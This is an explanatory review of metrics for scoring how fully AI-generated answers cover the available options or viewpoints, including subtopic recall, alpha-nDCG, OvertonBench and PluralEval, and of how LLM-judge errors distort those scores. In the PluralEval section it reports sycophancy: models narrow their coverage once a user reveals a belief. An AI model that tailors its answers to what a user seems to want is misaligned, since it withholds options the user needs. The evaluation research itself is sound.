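Language models can mistake two wordings of the same idea for two different ideas. Nie and colleagues took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating site, and had GPT-4o rewrite each in five ways. They combined some of the rewrites into passages and asked 12 models how many distinct opinions each passage contained. The best model, QwQ-32B, gave the exact number for 36.2% of passages. GPT-4o was correct for 29.2%, and people for only 44.0%.

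All 12 models miscounted the opinions in 47 of the passages. On these, 71.5% of the counts were too high and 24.6% too low. One passage had eight parts but only four opinions, because four of the parts argued that pressure to conform at school harms students' mental health. The 71.5% comes from the hardest passages, so it is not an overall error rate. Today's best models may also do better than those tested.

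Overcounting has less effect on coverage when there is a reference list. Answer B has three passages on the written demand. If a judge mistakes them for three options but matches them all to row (a), coverage is still 4/6. Overcounting does distort validity, because the denominator is the number of options named. For example, if an answer proposes a demand letter in three different ways and also one unsuitable option, its validity is 1/2, but it would be scored 3/4 if the three versions weren't merged.

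Choosing from a list also seems easier than counting without one. When Nie and colleagues gave models one rewritten opinion and all the original opinions on its topic, the best model found the source 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people. When most models made a mistake, they usually chose another opinion on the same side. One rewritten opinion said that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also mentioned local communities. It came from "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" but was easy to confuse with "Trophy hunting benefits local communities". Advice can overlap in the same way. If an answer suggests asking a tenants' union to arrange mediation, the judge should be able to match that suggestion to both (b) and (d).

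Models can also misjudge stance. In another test, models had to say which side a passage favoured overall. Every model got the same 34 passages wrong, and 20 of these conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. "Court is slow and the fee may not be worth it, but it's your best chance" has the same structure, so a judge model might record it as advice against going to court.

### How much an answer has to say

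Answer C gives each of the six options a single line. Whether this counts as covering them depends on the evaluator's threshold. Researchers who score generated reports have faced the same question about nuggets.

Much of this work is about *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer based on them. TREC's RAG track in 2024 had 301 queries, with answers of up to 400 words. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, used these to test AutoNuggetizer, which automates a method that TREC introduced for question answering in 2003. It works in three steps:

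1. GPT-4o reads relevant documents and builds a list of up to 20 nuggets. It labels each one "vital", if a good answer must include it, or "okay", if it is worthwhile but not essential.
2. GPT-4o reads an answer and labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.
3. The main score is the number of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, divided by the number of vital nuggets.

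One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep and colleagues show five of its nuggets, four of them vital. The sample answer fully supported two of the vital ones, including that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans. It partially supported another, that rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, and left out the wars they waged to capture more people. On the four vital nuggets shown, the answer scores 2/4, or 0.50. If partial support earned half a point, it would score 2.5/4, or 0.63.

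The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as people's scores did. Across 45 sets of answers to 36 queries, Kendall's tau was 0.887 when human assessors had edited the nuggets and labelled the answers, so the two rankings put about 94% of pairs in the same order. On 20 other queries, for which people had written the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727.

The scores were less reliable for individual queries. For the 36 queries with edited nuggets, ranking each query separately gave an average tau of 0.490, which means about 75% of pairs were in the same order. Tau rose to 0.662, or about 83% of pairs, when GPT-4o did only the matching, using nuggets that people had edited. If evaluators have time for only some human work, checking the list seems a good use of it. Editing the nuggets took about an hour per query, while writing them from scratch took two and a half.

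GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors. Given the same edited nuggets, the assessors marked 35.6% as supported and 6.6% as partially supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% and 18.7%. Because partial support scores zero, this difference lowers the average score over all nuggets by about eight percentage points. A different model or prompt might give different results.

More recent projects show similar levels of error on related tasks. In TREC's 2025 RAGTIME track, on writing reports from news in several languages, people compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one. But the organisers counted a nugget as covered only if the documents cited for the sentence fully supported it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini filled in 7,961 missing judgments about whether a document supported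 a sentence. In a test on 1,000 judgments that people had made, people agreed with 81.5% of the model's positive judgments (its *precision*), and the model found 81.4% of the cases that people had marked as positive (its *recall*).

Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes by the human assessors. To build CoverageBench, Samuel and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B decide which documents contained which nuggets. On RAGTIME, the model found only 72% of the links between documents and nuggets that the assessors' work implied. But when the researchers examined 60 of the links it had missed, only 17 were real. If that sample is typical and the links the model found are correct, its true recall is about 90%.

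There is no standard threshold for coverage. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for grading documents that requires detailed treatment of each part of a request and excludes "mere mentions". *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a system that rates how well a report addresses each nugget from 0 to 5. Converting such ratings to a yes or no requires a cutoff. Tu and colleagues, for example, count ratings of 4 or more as coverage when they train their search system.

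Answer C covers 6/6 options if a mention is enough, but perhaps 0/6 if the answer must explain how to pursue each one. For advice, a clear mention seems the better minimum, because a tenant can ask how mediation works only after hearing of it. Evaluators can separately report the share of options that an answer explains.

### How judge errors change the scores

Agreement between several judge models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people rated legal analyses for comprehensiveness. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). Since the people barely agreed, their average is an unreliable standard too. Whether an answer names a particular option is a narrower question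 and should be easier to agree on.

Even a fairly good judge distorts coverage in a predictable way. Suppose it finds 90% of the options that answers cover and wrongly credits 10% of those they don't. If an answer covers 4 of 20 listed options, the judge finds 3.6 of the 4 on average and wrongly credits 1.6 of the other 16. That makes 5.2 out of 20, so true coverage of 0.20 looks like 0.26. In general:

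observed coverage = 0.9 × true coverage + 0.1 × (1 − true coverage) = 0.1 + 0.8 × true coverage

| True coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |

The judge's errors raise low scores and lower high scores, so a true difference of 0.70 between two models shrinks to 0.56. The models' order stays the same as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates for both.

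If the judge's error rates differ between models, the models' order can change. Suppose model X has true coverage of 0.60, which the judge scores as 0.58. Model Y has true coverage of 0.55, and the judge correctly credits 90% of the options its answers cover. But the answers are long and discuss many related topics, so the judge also wrongly credits 25% of the options they don't cover. Model Y's observed coverage is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.61, which puts it ahead of X.

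Evaluators who know the error rates can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of covered options that it finds, and its *specificity*, the share of uncovered options that it correctly rejects:

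estimated coverage = (observed coverage + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Both rates are 0.9 in the example, so an observed score of 0.26 gives (0.26 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.20. The formula works for averages over many answers but not for single answers. For instance, if the judge finds none of the six deposit options in an answer, the formula gives coverage of −0.125.

The formula also magnifies chance errors when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is only 0.2, so an error of 0.02 in the observed score becomes 0.10 in the estimate. Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from human labels, so evaluators need enough labels of both covered and uncovered options. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from only three items, and three of the four corrected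 rates were negative.

Correcting every model's scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and Gemma was 12.7 points behind in its raw scores. After both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma was 33.0 points behind.

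The best results came from PPI++, which uses human labels for each model separately. It starts with the average human score on a sample of a model's answers, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's average scores on the remaining answers and on the sample. Suppose average coverage in the sample is 0.50 according to people and 0.55 according to the judge, and the judge's average for the remaining answers is 0.60. The full adjustment adds 0.05, for an estimate of 0.55. PPI++ makes a smaller adjustment when the judge is less reliable. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

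Even a better judge can misrank two models that are close. On mathematics questions, Gemma was ahead of the other model by only 0.3 points. Fiedler found no clear difference in how well Mistral Large judged the two models, yet Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

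## Subtopic recall, the share of listed options that an answer names

After matching an answer to the reference list, evaluators can score it with a simple fraction. Zhai and colleagues introduced this score for search results in 2003 and called it *subtopic recall*. It shows how much of the list a person has met after reading the first K documents:

subtopic recall at K = different subtopics in the first K documents ÷ subtopics on the list

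For the deposit request, the score rises whenever a passage adds a new option.

| Passages read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | | | |
| Answer B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In full, Answer A names three of the six listed options, for a recall of 0.50, and Answer B names four, for a recall of 0.67. A tenant who stops after three passages sees more options in A, because two of B's first three passages are about the written demand.

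### Allowing for how hard a request is

The same score can mean different things for different requests because the lists vary in length. The lists for the 20 TREC topics averaged 20 subtopics but ranged from seven to 56. Three documents that each cover a different subtopic give a recall of 3/7, or 0.43, on the shortest list and 3/56, or 0.05, on the longest.

Subtopic recall also depends on how the available documents cover the subtopics. Zhai and colleagues imagine two topics, shown here with ten relevant documents each. The first topic has ten subtopics, and every document covers a different one. The second has 20 subtopics, and every document covers one of its own plus the same ten shared ones. After one document, recall is 1/10 on the first topic and 11/20 on the second. The results for the second topic also look much more repetitive. No search engine could have achieved higher recall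 on either topic or avoided the repetition.

Their solution was to compare each ranking with the best possible ranking of the same documents. They called the result *subtopic precision*:

subtopic precision at recall r = documents the best ranking needs to reach r ÷ documents the actual ranking needs

On both imaginary topics, every ranking scores 1. If the best possible answer to the tenant covers one new option per passage, it reaches a recall of 0.50 after three passages. Answer A also needs three, so it scores 1. Answer B needs five, so it scores 3/5, or 0.60.

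Subtopic precision counts documents but ignores how much each one repeats. *Weighted subtopic precision* replaces the document count with a penalty. Zhai and colleagues, in their experiments, added one unit for each document and one for each subtopic in it, even if the reader had already seen that subtopic.

Suppose an advice charity has three leaflets about deposits:

| Leaflet | Options in it |
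|---|---|
| 1 | (a), (b), (c) |
| 2 | (d), (e), (f) |
| 3 | (a), (b), (d), (e) |

Leaflets 1 and 2 together cover every option. But a search engine that always picks the leaflet with the most new options starts with leaflet 3, and then needs both of the others to add (c) and (f). It uses three leaflets when two are enough, so its subtopic precision at full recall is 2/3, or 0.67. Weighted subtopic precision adds the number of leaflets to the number of times they mention an option. This total is 2 + 6 = 8 for the best ranking and 3 + 10 = 13 for the engine's, so the engine's weighted score is 8/13, or 0.62. The weighted score is lower because the tenant has to read about four of the options twice.

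With three leaflets, it is easy to see which two to choose. In general, finding the fewest documents that cover a whole list is a *set-covering problem*. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Zhai and colleagues had about 40 relevant documents per topic, enough to form more than a trillion selections.

In practice, the researchers found the smallest number of documents for all 20 topics and the lowest cost for 19. For those 19 topics, a *greedy* method, which always picks the document with the most new subtopics, kept weighted subtopic precision above 99.6% up to a recall of 0.9, but precision fell to 84% at full recall.

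### Why the formula transfers so easily

Subtopic precision is hard to apply to generated advice, because a language model does not choose from a fixed set of leaflets and could name all six options in one sentence. B needs six passages to reach a recall of 0.67. If that one sentence counts as the best possible answer, the best answer needs only one passage, and B's subtopic precision at that recall is 1/6. If each passage may contain only one option, the best answer needs four passages, and B's subtopic precision is 4/6. The score therefore depends on how the evaluator divides the text.

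Subtopic recall for a whole answer avoids this problem. It requires only a list of options and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the answer names each one, with no ranking, division into passages or best possible answer. Some requests are still harder than others, but evaluators can account for this by giving every model the same requests and comparing models only on those.

The formula is simple because it leaves out most of what distinguishes good advice from bad. Answer A would still score 0.50 if its passages were in reverse order, or if it gave court five paragraphs and mediation half a sentence. An answer that suggests only the tenants' union, the housing authority and dropping the matter also scores 0.50, though these options suit far fewer senders.

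Length doesn't affect subtopic recall either, so Answer B isn't penalized for being twice as long as Answer A. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (a 2026 paper) trains models to present more perspectives, and reports that the comparison models wrote substantially longer answers without a length limit. Coverage comparisons are easier to interpret if every model has the same word limit.

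An average score also hides which options are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes research on viewpoints for reporting how much a model covers but not which topics it leaves out. Suppose one model always omits legal aid and another omits a different option each time. Their average scores could be equal, but nobody who used the first model would hear about legal aid from it. Evaluators can show this difference by reporting how often each model names each listed option.

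### Adding validity

Recall also ignores whether the other suggestions in an answer are good. Search researchers had a similar problem when they tried to reduce repetition. An irrelevant document seldom repeats what the relevant ones say, so a system that favors new material tends to rank irrelevant documents higher.

Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. When they reordered only relevant documents, combining relevance with novelty improved the results at all but the lowest levels of recall. When the set included irrelevant documents, putting more weight on novelty lowered average subtopic precision from 0.332 to 0.305, while putting more weight on relevance raised it slightly, to 0.339. The same problem arises with advice, because a made-up remedy differs from all the real ones and so counts as novel.

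Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing people's differing preferences, therefore pair coverage with validity. Their coverage formula is subtopic recall applied to viewpoints, and their validity formula also works for options:

validity = listed options in the answer ÷ all options in the answer

Both formulas count each option once, however many times the answer repeats it.

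The validity formula counts any option missing from the list as unsound, so someone still has to check the unlisted options. If Answer A also suggested splitting the disputed sum, the formula would lower its validity from 3/3 to 3/4, even though the suggestion is reasonable.

To get a single number, evaluators often take the *harmonic mean* of the two, which search researchers call F1:

harmonic mean = 2 × coverage × validity ÷ (coverage + validity)

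| Answer | Coverage | Validity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.80 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An answer with a coverage of 1.00 and a validity of 0.02 has an ordinary average of 0.51 but a harmonic mean of 0.04. Answer C covers the whole list, but its validity of 0.30 brings its harmonic mean down to 0.46.

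The harmonic mean gives coverage and validity equal weight, which may be wrong for advice. A tenant who never hears about mediation loses one way of getting the money back, while a tenant who withholds rent on bad advice could lose their home. It's safer to report both numbers and use the mean only as a summary.

### OvertonBench

The closest modern uses of subtopic recall measure coverage of viewpoints instead of options. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, defined *Overton pluralism* as presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They proposed measuring precision and recall against a list of such answers, and named advice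 as one application.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. It has 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about everyday values, such as "Is piracy theft?". They recruited 1,208 people in the US, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person did three things for each of three questions:

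1. They wrote a short answer giving their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten other people's answers, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The votes determined the list of viewpoints. An algorithm put people who voted alike into groups and chose the number of groups separately for each question. People approved of 85% of the answers they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion.

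A model's answer covers a group if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a question is the fraction of groups the answer covers, which is subtopic recall with groups of people as the subtopics. Another version weights each group by its size (see intent-aware metrics).

The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | All 60 questions | Politics | Everyday values |
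|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The paper's summary gives the range as 0.35 to 0.41, compared with 0.169 for answers that each covered exactly one group. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a group as covered if any of the eight models satisfied it, the score rose to 0.687. So even people who read all eight answers would often have found none that satisfied their group.

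The overall ranking is weak evidence of which model is best, because only Gemma's score was clearly different from the average. DeepSeek V3 came first on everyday values but last on politics, while o4-mini came first on politics but second to last on everyday values. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe today's best models.

The way the algorithm divided people into groups probably lowered the scores. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions had an average of 9.6 groups. The question about gay conversion therapy had 13. Several models satisfied two of those groups, which together included 82% of the participants, and scored 2/13, or 0.15. The remaining 18% is about 11 people, so the other 11 groups must have had about one person each. Some of these people may have held a distinct view, but others may have voted unusually on the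 few answers they saw. Deciding whether to count each of them as a separate group raises the same difficulty as deciding whether three routes to court are one option or three.

The cutoff also affects the results. Suppose five people rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2. Most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, which is below the cutoff, so the group doesn't count as covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recalculated the scores with cutoffs from 3.6 to 3.9. The top three models stayed the same, but Kendall's tau with the original ranking was typically 0.64, so about five of the 28 model pairs changed order.

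### The automated version of OvertonBench

Collecting ratings from 1,208 people for each new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings for the 15 political questions. For each prediction, they gave Gemini what the person had written about the question and the person's ratings of other models' answers to it.

Gemini's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predictions that used only the person's average rating of the other seven answers were off by 0.70, so most of the accuracy seems to come from accounting for how generously each person rates.

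The main result for the automated version is a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, ranked all eight models again, and repeated this for each model. Seven of the eight scores in every ranking were therefore still human, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. The prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would move it from seventh place to second, yet that ranking would still have a correlation of about 0.64 with the human ranking.

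Ranking the models using only their predicted scores is a harder test. The published figures then give a correlation of about 0.26 with the human scores. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude, which has the highest predicted score and the second-lowest human score. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

Replacing one model at a time resembles one real use, comparing a new model with several that people have already rated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the automated version this way to score three newer models: Grok-4 (0.348), GPT-5.1 (0.327) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.188). GPT-5.1 ranked third of the 11 models, but if its predicted score were too high by about 0.10, as Claude's was, its true rank would be ninth.

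*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same judge to score how well answers represent particular political groups, and cites the 0.88 as the judge's correlation with human ratings. But 0.88 was the correlation for rankings of models. For individual ratings, it was 0.66.

### PluralEval

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which draws its list of opinions from about 1,200 existing discussions in Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. The method breaks the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion, and summarizes each group. A judge model then identifies which of these opinions a model's answer expresses, which gives precision, recall and F1.

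This method is closer to measuring option coverage, because it counts an opinion as covered when the answer states it, without asking people whether they feel represented. Its lists are also quicker to produce than OvertonBench's, though they contain only what Reddit users chose to post.

The main finding is that coverage falls when the user reveals a belief. Mundada and colleagues attribute this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Revealing a belief also affected how well models judged which of two opinions was more popular. In one test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2%.

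The same could easily happen with advice. A tenant who writes "I'm thinking of suing, what can I do?" may hear less about mediation than one who only asks what to do. Evaluators could send both versions and compare the coverage. Some narrowing may be reasonable, since the tenant has said what they are considering, but leaving out an option that suited them better would be a problem.

Mundada and colleagues measured the drop in coverage by pooling several answers to each prompt. A reviewer objected that people normally get only one answer. If three answers each name two of the six options for the deposit, with no overlap, the pooled coverage is 6/6, but a tenant who gets one of those answers sees only 2/6. Pooled coverage measures what a model can suggest, so it shouldn't be used as a measure of a single answer's coverage.

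The judge is another source of error. When two people checked 100 of its decisions, it agreed with them 80% of the time. Most of its mistakes came from being too lenient, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a slightly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects all models alike, so comparisons between them remain valid. That holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

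The reviewers also asked whether people see answers with higher scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this would be hard to test, because people would need to know all the crowd's opinions to judge how many an answer covered.

### Feeling represented is different from hearing an option

The same answer can score very differently on OvertonBench and on a list of options. One OvertonBench question asks whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights". About 61% of participants were in a group that wanted stricter laws. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six groups and scored zero. These models probably did mention stricter gun laws, since the question itself did, but in a way that left supporters feeling only partly represented.

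These models would probably have covered at least the largest group if naming a position were enough to count as covering it. The stricter standard makes sense for political questions, since an answer can mention a view only to dismiss it. It would often be too strict for advice, since a tenant can follow up on a clear mention of mediation without feeling that the answer takes their side.

Ratings also create a trade-off that a list doesn't have. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the answer, and that longer answers are harder to read. It says OvertonBench's score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives. That is true of the idea behind the score but may not be true of the ratings, because a group no longer counts as covered if a new paragraph lowers its average rating from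 4.1 to 3.9. With a list of options, an answer that adds mediation still names the written demand. A perfect score is therefore always possible on a list, but it may not be possible in OvertonBench if two groups each want the answer to take their side.

Viewpoints and options would need different lists even if the test for coverage were the same. In one of OvertonBench's everyday questions, the user lent a friend £100, has waited a month longer than agreed, and wants to know how to raise it tactfully. Two people who agree that friendship matters more than money might still recommend different options, one a friendly reminder and the other writing off the loan. Other people might recommend the same reminder because they think adults should pay their debts. Grouping people by their opinions could therefore merge different options or list one option several times.

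The test for what belongs on the list differs too. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a viewpoint can be reasonable because many people hold it, but an option isn't sound just because it is popular. If half of all tenants believed that a landlord who misses a deadline automatically owes them double the deposit, whether they could claim the money would still depend on the law where they live.

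## Alpha-nDCG, which discounts repetition and late mention

Subtopic recall gives Answer B full credit for its four options, even though half its passages are about the same letter and the tenants' union doesn't come up until the fifth passage. Alpha-nDCG, which Clarke and colleagues proposed in 2008, is a score for ranked search results that accounts for both repetition and order. TREC ranked systems by it in 2009, when its web track first tested diversity, according to *How Intuitive Are Diversified Search Metrics?* (Sakai, 2013).

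Alpha-nDCG adds a setting, alpha, to an older metric called *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG. nDCG adds up the value of the documents in a list, giving less weight to those further down, and divides the total by the highest possible total. Alpha, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much value a subtopic loses when it is repeated.

### How errors in judgment become a penalty for repetition

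The penalty comes from an assumption about mistakes in relevance judgments. Clarke and colleagues treat what a person needs as a set of nuggets, and they call a document relevant if it contains at least one of them. If the nuggets are independent of each other, then:

chance that a document is relevant = 1 − (1 − w₁ × c₁) × (1 − w₂ × c₂) × …

Here w is the chance that the person wants a nugget, and c is the chance that the document contains it. The formula has one bracket for each nugget.

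An assessor has marked each nugget yes or no, according to whether the document contains it. Clarke and colleagues assume that a yes is right with probability alpha and that a no is always right, which they admit is crude. So c is alpha after a yes and 0 after a no. Because they have no data on what people want, they give every nugget the same w.

Now suppose an assessor has marked three passages as proposing a written demand, and alpha is 0.5. The second passage helps the tenant only if the first judgment was wrong, so it is worth half as much. The third helps only if both earlier judgments were wrong, so it is worth a quarter. In general, a nugget that assessors have already found in r earlier documents keeps (1 − alpha)^r of its value. After some simplification, this gives:

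gain of a document = sum of (1 − alpha)^r over the nuggets it contains

If alpha is 0, repeats keep their full value and the metric is ordinary nDCG, with each document's value equal to the number of nuggets in it. If alpha is 1, repeats are worth nothing.

Taken literally, alpha is the share of positive judgments that are right. Clarke and colleagues used text patterns to find nuggets in documents that nobody had judged. Because the patterns had a precision of 36%, the researchers suggested an alpha of 0.36, which leaves a second mention with 64% of its value. A more accurate judge would make the penalty harsher. If 95% of a judge model's positive decisions were right, a second mention would keep only 5% of its value. This is hard to defend, because a second passage on the demand letter helps the tenant equally whoever judged the first. In practice, alpha controls how heavily repetition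 is penalized, and TREC set it to 0.5.

The simplification also changes what the formula measures. Suppose a tenant wants to hear about every option and alpha is 0.5. Under the original formula, a passage with one new option has a 0.50 chance of being relevant, and a passage with six has a 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.98, chance, about twice as high. Under the simplified formula, the second passage has six times the gain of the first. That is better for measuring coverage, but it makes the score depend heavily on how many options fall into one passage.

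### Discounting by rank and comparing with the best order

The next step is to divide each document's gain by log₂(1 + rank), to allow for the effort of reading that far down the list. The divisors for the first six ranks are 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32, 2.58 and 2.81. The discount is fairly gentle, since a document in sixth place keeps more than a third of the gain it would have in first.

Alpha-nDCG then divides the running total by the total for the best possible order of the same documents. In the cruise-line example, the top article answers two of the six questions, including which company tried to take over the cruise line in 1999. The next two articles both answer that question again. A better order would put the fifth article second, because it answers two new questions, and the article about the private island third.

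| Rank | Gain | Total after discount | Gain in best order | Best total after discount | Alpha-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.315 | 2 | 3.262 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.440 | 1 | 3.762 | 0.649 |

Finding the best order is difficult in the same way as set covering, so evaluators again use a greedy method, which can miss the best order. With the advice charity's three leaflets and alpha at 1, the greedy method picks leaflet 3 first and reaches a total of 4.63 after two leaflets. Leaflets 1 and 2 together total 4.89, so a search engine that picked them would score 1.06. Clarke and colleagues expect this to be unusual and would give such an engine a perfect score.

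The choice of alpha can change the result of an experiment. Clarke and colleagues tested two versions of a standard technique that expands a query with words from the first results it returns. With alpha at 0, expansion improved the scores at most depths. With alpha at 0.5, the improvement disappeared, and at higher values expansion scored lower than the original query, though not significantly. The technique seems to find more documents like the ones already at the top.

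Clarke and colleagues concede several weaknesses, including that nuggets are not independent when a query has unrelated meanings, as "UPS" does. An obscure meaning with many nuggets could then outweigh a common one with few. Options also depend on each other. A tenant who gets the money back with a letter no longer needs the court, and a tenant who is afraid of confrontation may want neither.

They also worry that a short list of nuggets leaves out much of what documents contain. A document that repeats a nugget may add information that isn't on the list, such as a draft of the demand letter. Partial credit for repeats partly accounts for this, and for the reassurance that repetition can give, but a passage that adds nothing new gets the same credit.

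### The deposit answers and the choice of cutoff

We score the deposit answers by comparing them with an ideal answer. The simplest ideal answer has six passages, each on a different option, so every passage has a gain of 1. The table uses an alpha of 0.5.

| Passages counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the latest passage in A | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Gain of the latest passage in B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
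| Alpha-nDCG of A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Alpha-nDCG of B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Answer A scores higher than Answer B if the evaluator stops at three or four passages, and B scores higher at five or six. At a depth of three, A gets a perfect score although it omits half the options, because three single-option passages can name at most three options. At a depth of six, A gets no credit for the three passages it lacks, the same as if it had added three useless ones.

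The cutoff has a natural meaning in web search, where result pages have a fixed length and the results continue past it, but an answer has nothing after its end. For a single cutoff, the number of options on the option list seems the best choice, because it is the smallest depth at which a perfect score requires every option. The evaluator should choose the cutoff before seeing the scores.

Alpha-nDCG penalizes repetition less than its reputation suggests. If B dropped its two repeats of the written demand, its other options would move up, but its score at a depth of six would fall from 0.81 to 0.78. The score would fall because repeated options still get some credit, and nothing would fill the places left empty at the end. Dropping the repeats raises the score only if alpha is above about 0.6. This problem rarely comes up in search results, where another document would take the empty place.

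Alpha-nDCG doesn't directly penalize unsound suggestions either. Answer C scores a perfect 1.00 if its six sound options come first, whatever the other fourteen lines contain. If the six come last, it scores 0.43 at a depth of 20 and zero at a depth of six. Evaluators therefore need to report validity separately.

### An answer has no natural passages

All these scores require answers to be divided into passages. Search results are already divided into documents, but a generated answer might have paragraphs, bullet points, sentences that name three options at once, or an opening summary that lists everything before the details.

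The simplest solution is to treat the whole answer as one item, but this removes most of what makes alpha-nDCG different. At a depth of one, the rank divisor is 1 and there are no earlier items to repeat, so the gain is the number of listed options that the answer names. The ideal answer names all of them. The score is therefore:

options named ÷ options on the list

This is subtopic recall. Alpha has no effect on it, and B can repeat the written demand as often as it likes.

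Cutting the text into larger or smaller pieces gives results in between. The next table scores the same two answers with one, two or six original passages per piece. In each case, the ideal answer has that many options per piece, and the depth is just enough for it to name all six options.

| Size of each piece | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Two passages | 0.62 | 0.69 |
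| Whole answer | 0.50 | 0.67 |

B's score falls by 0.12 when its passages are paired, even though the text is the same. Its first two passages are both about the written demand, so they become one piece with a single option, while the ideal answer now has two options in its first piece. If one model writes long paragraphs and another writes bullet points, a difference between their scores could therefore be due to formatting.

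A fixed rule would at least treat every answer alike. In *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries*, Sakai, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose one for the summaries that search engines now put above their results. They count the opening overview, each section heading and each statement as one line each. They assume that readers start at the top and are equally likely to stop at any line, up to a maximum. For each stopping point, they average the quality of the lines so far, and the score is the mean of these averages. Good lines near the top raise the score more because more of the averages include them.

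This rule could work for advice if the score were changed. The score currently depends on each statement's relevance and its support in the cited documents, not on whether an earlier line already made the same point, so every passage in Answer B could get full marks. If evaluators used the shrinking gains from alpha-nDCG instead, A would score 1.00 and B 0.80, though neither figure would reflect the missing options.

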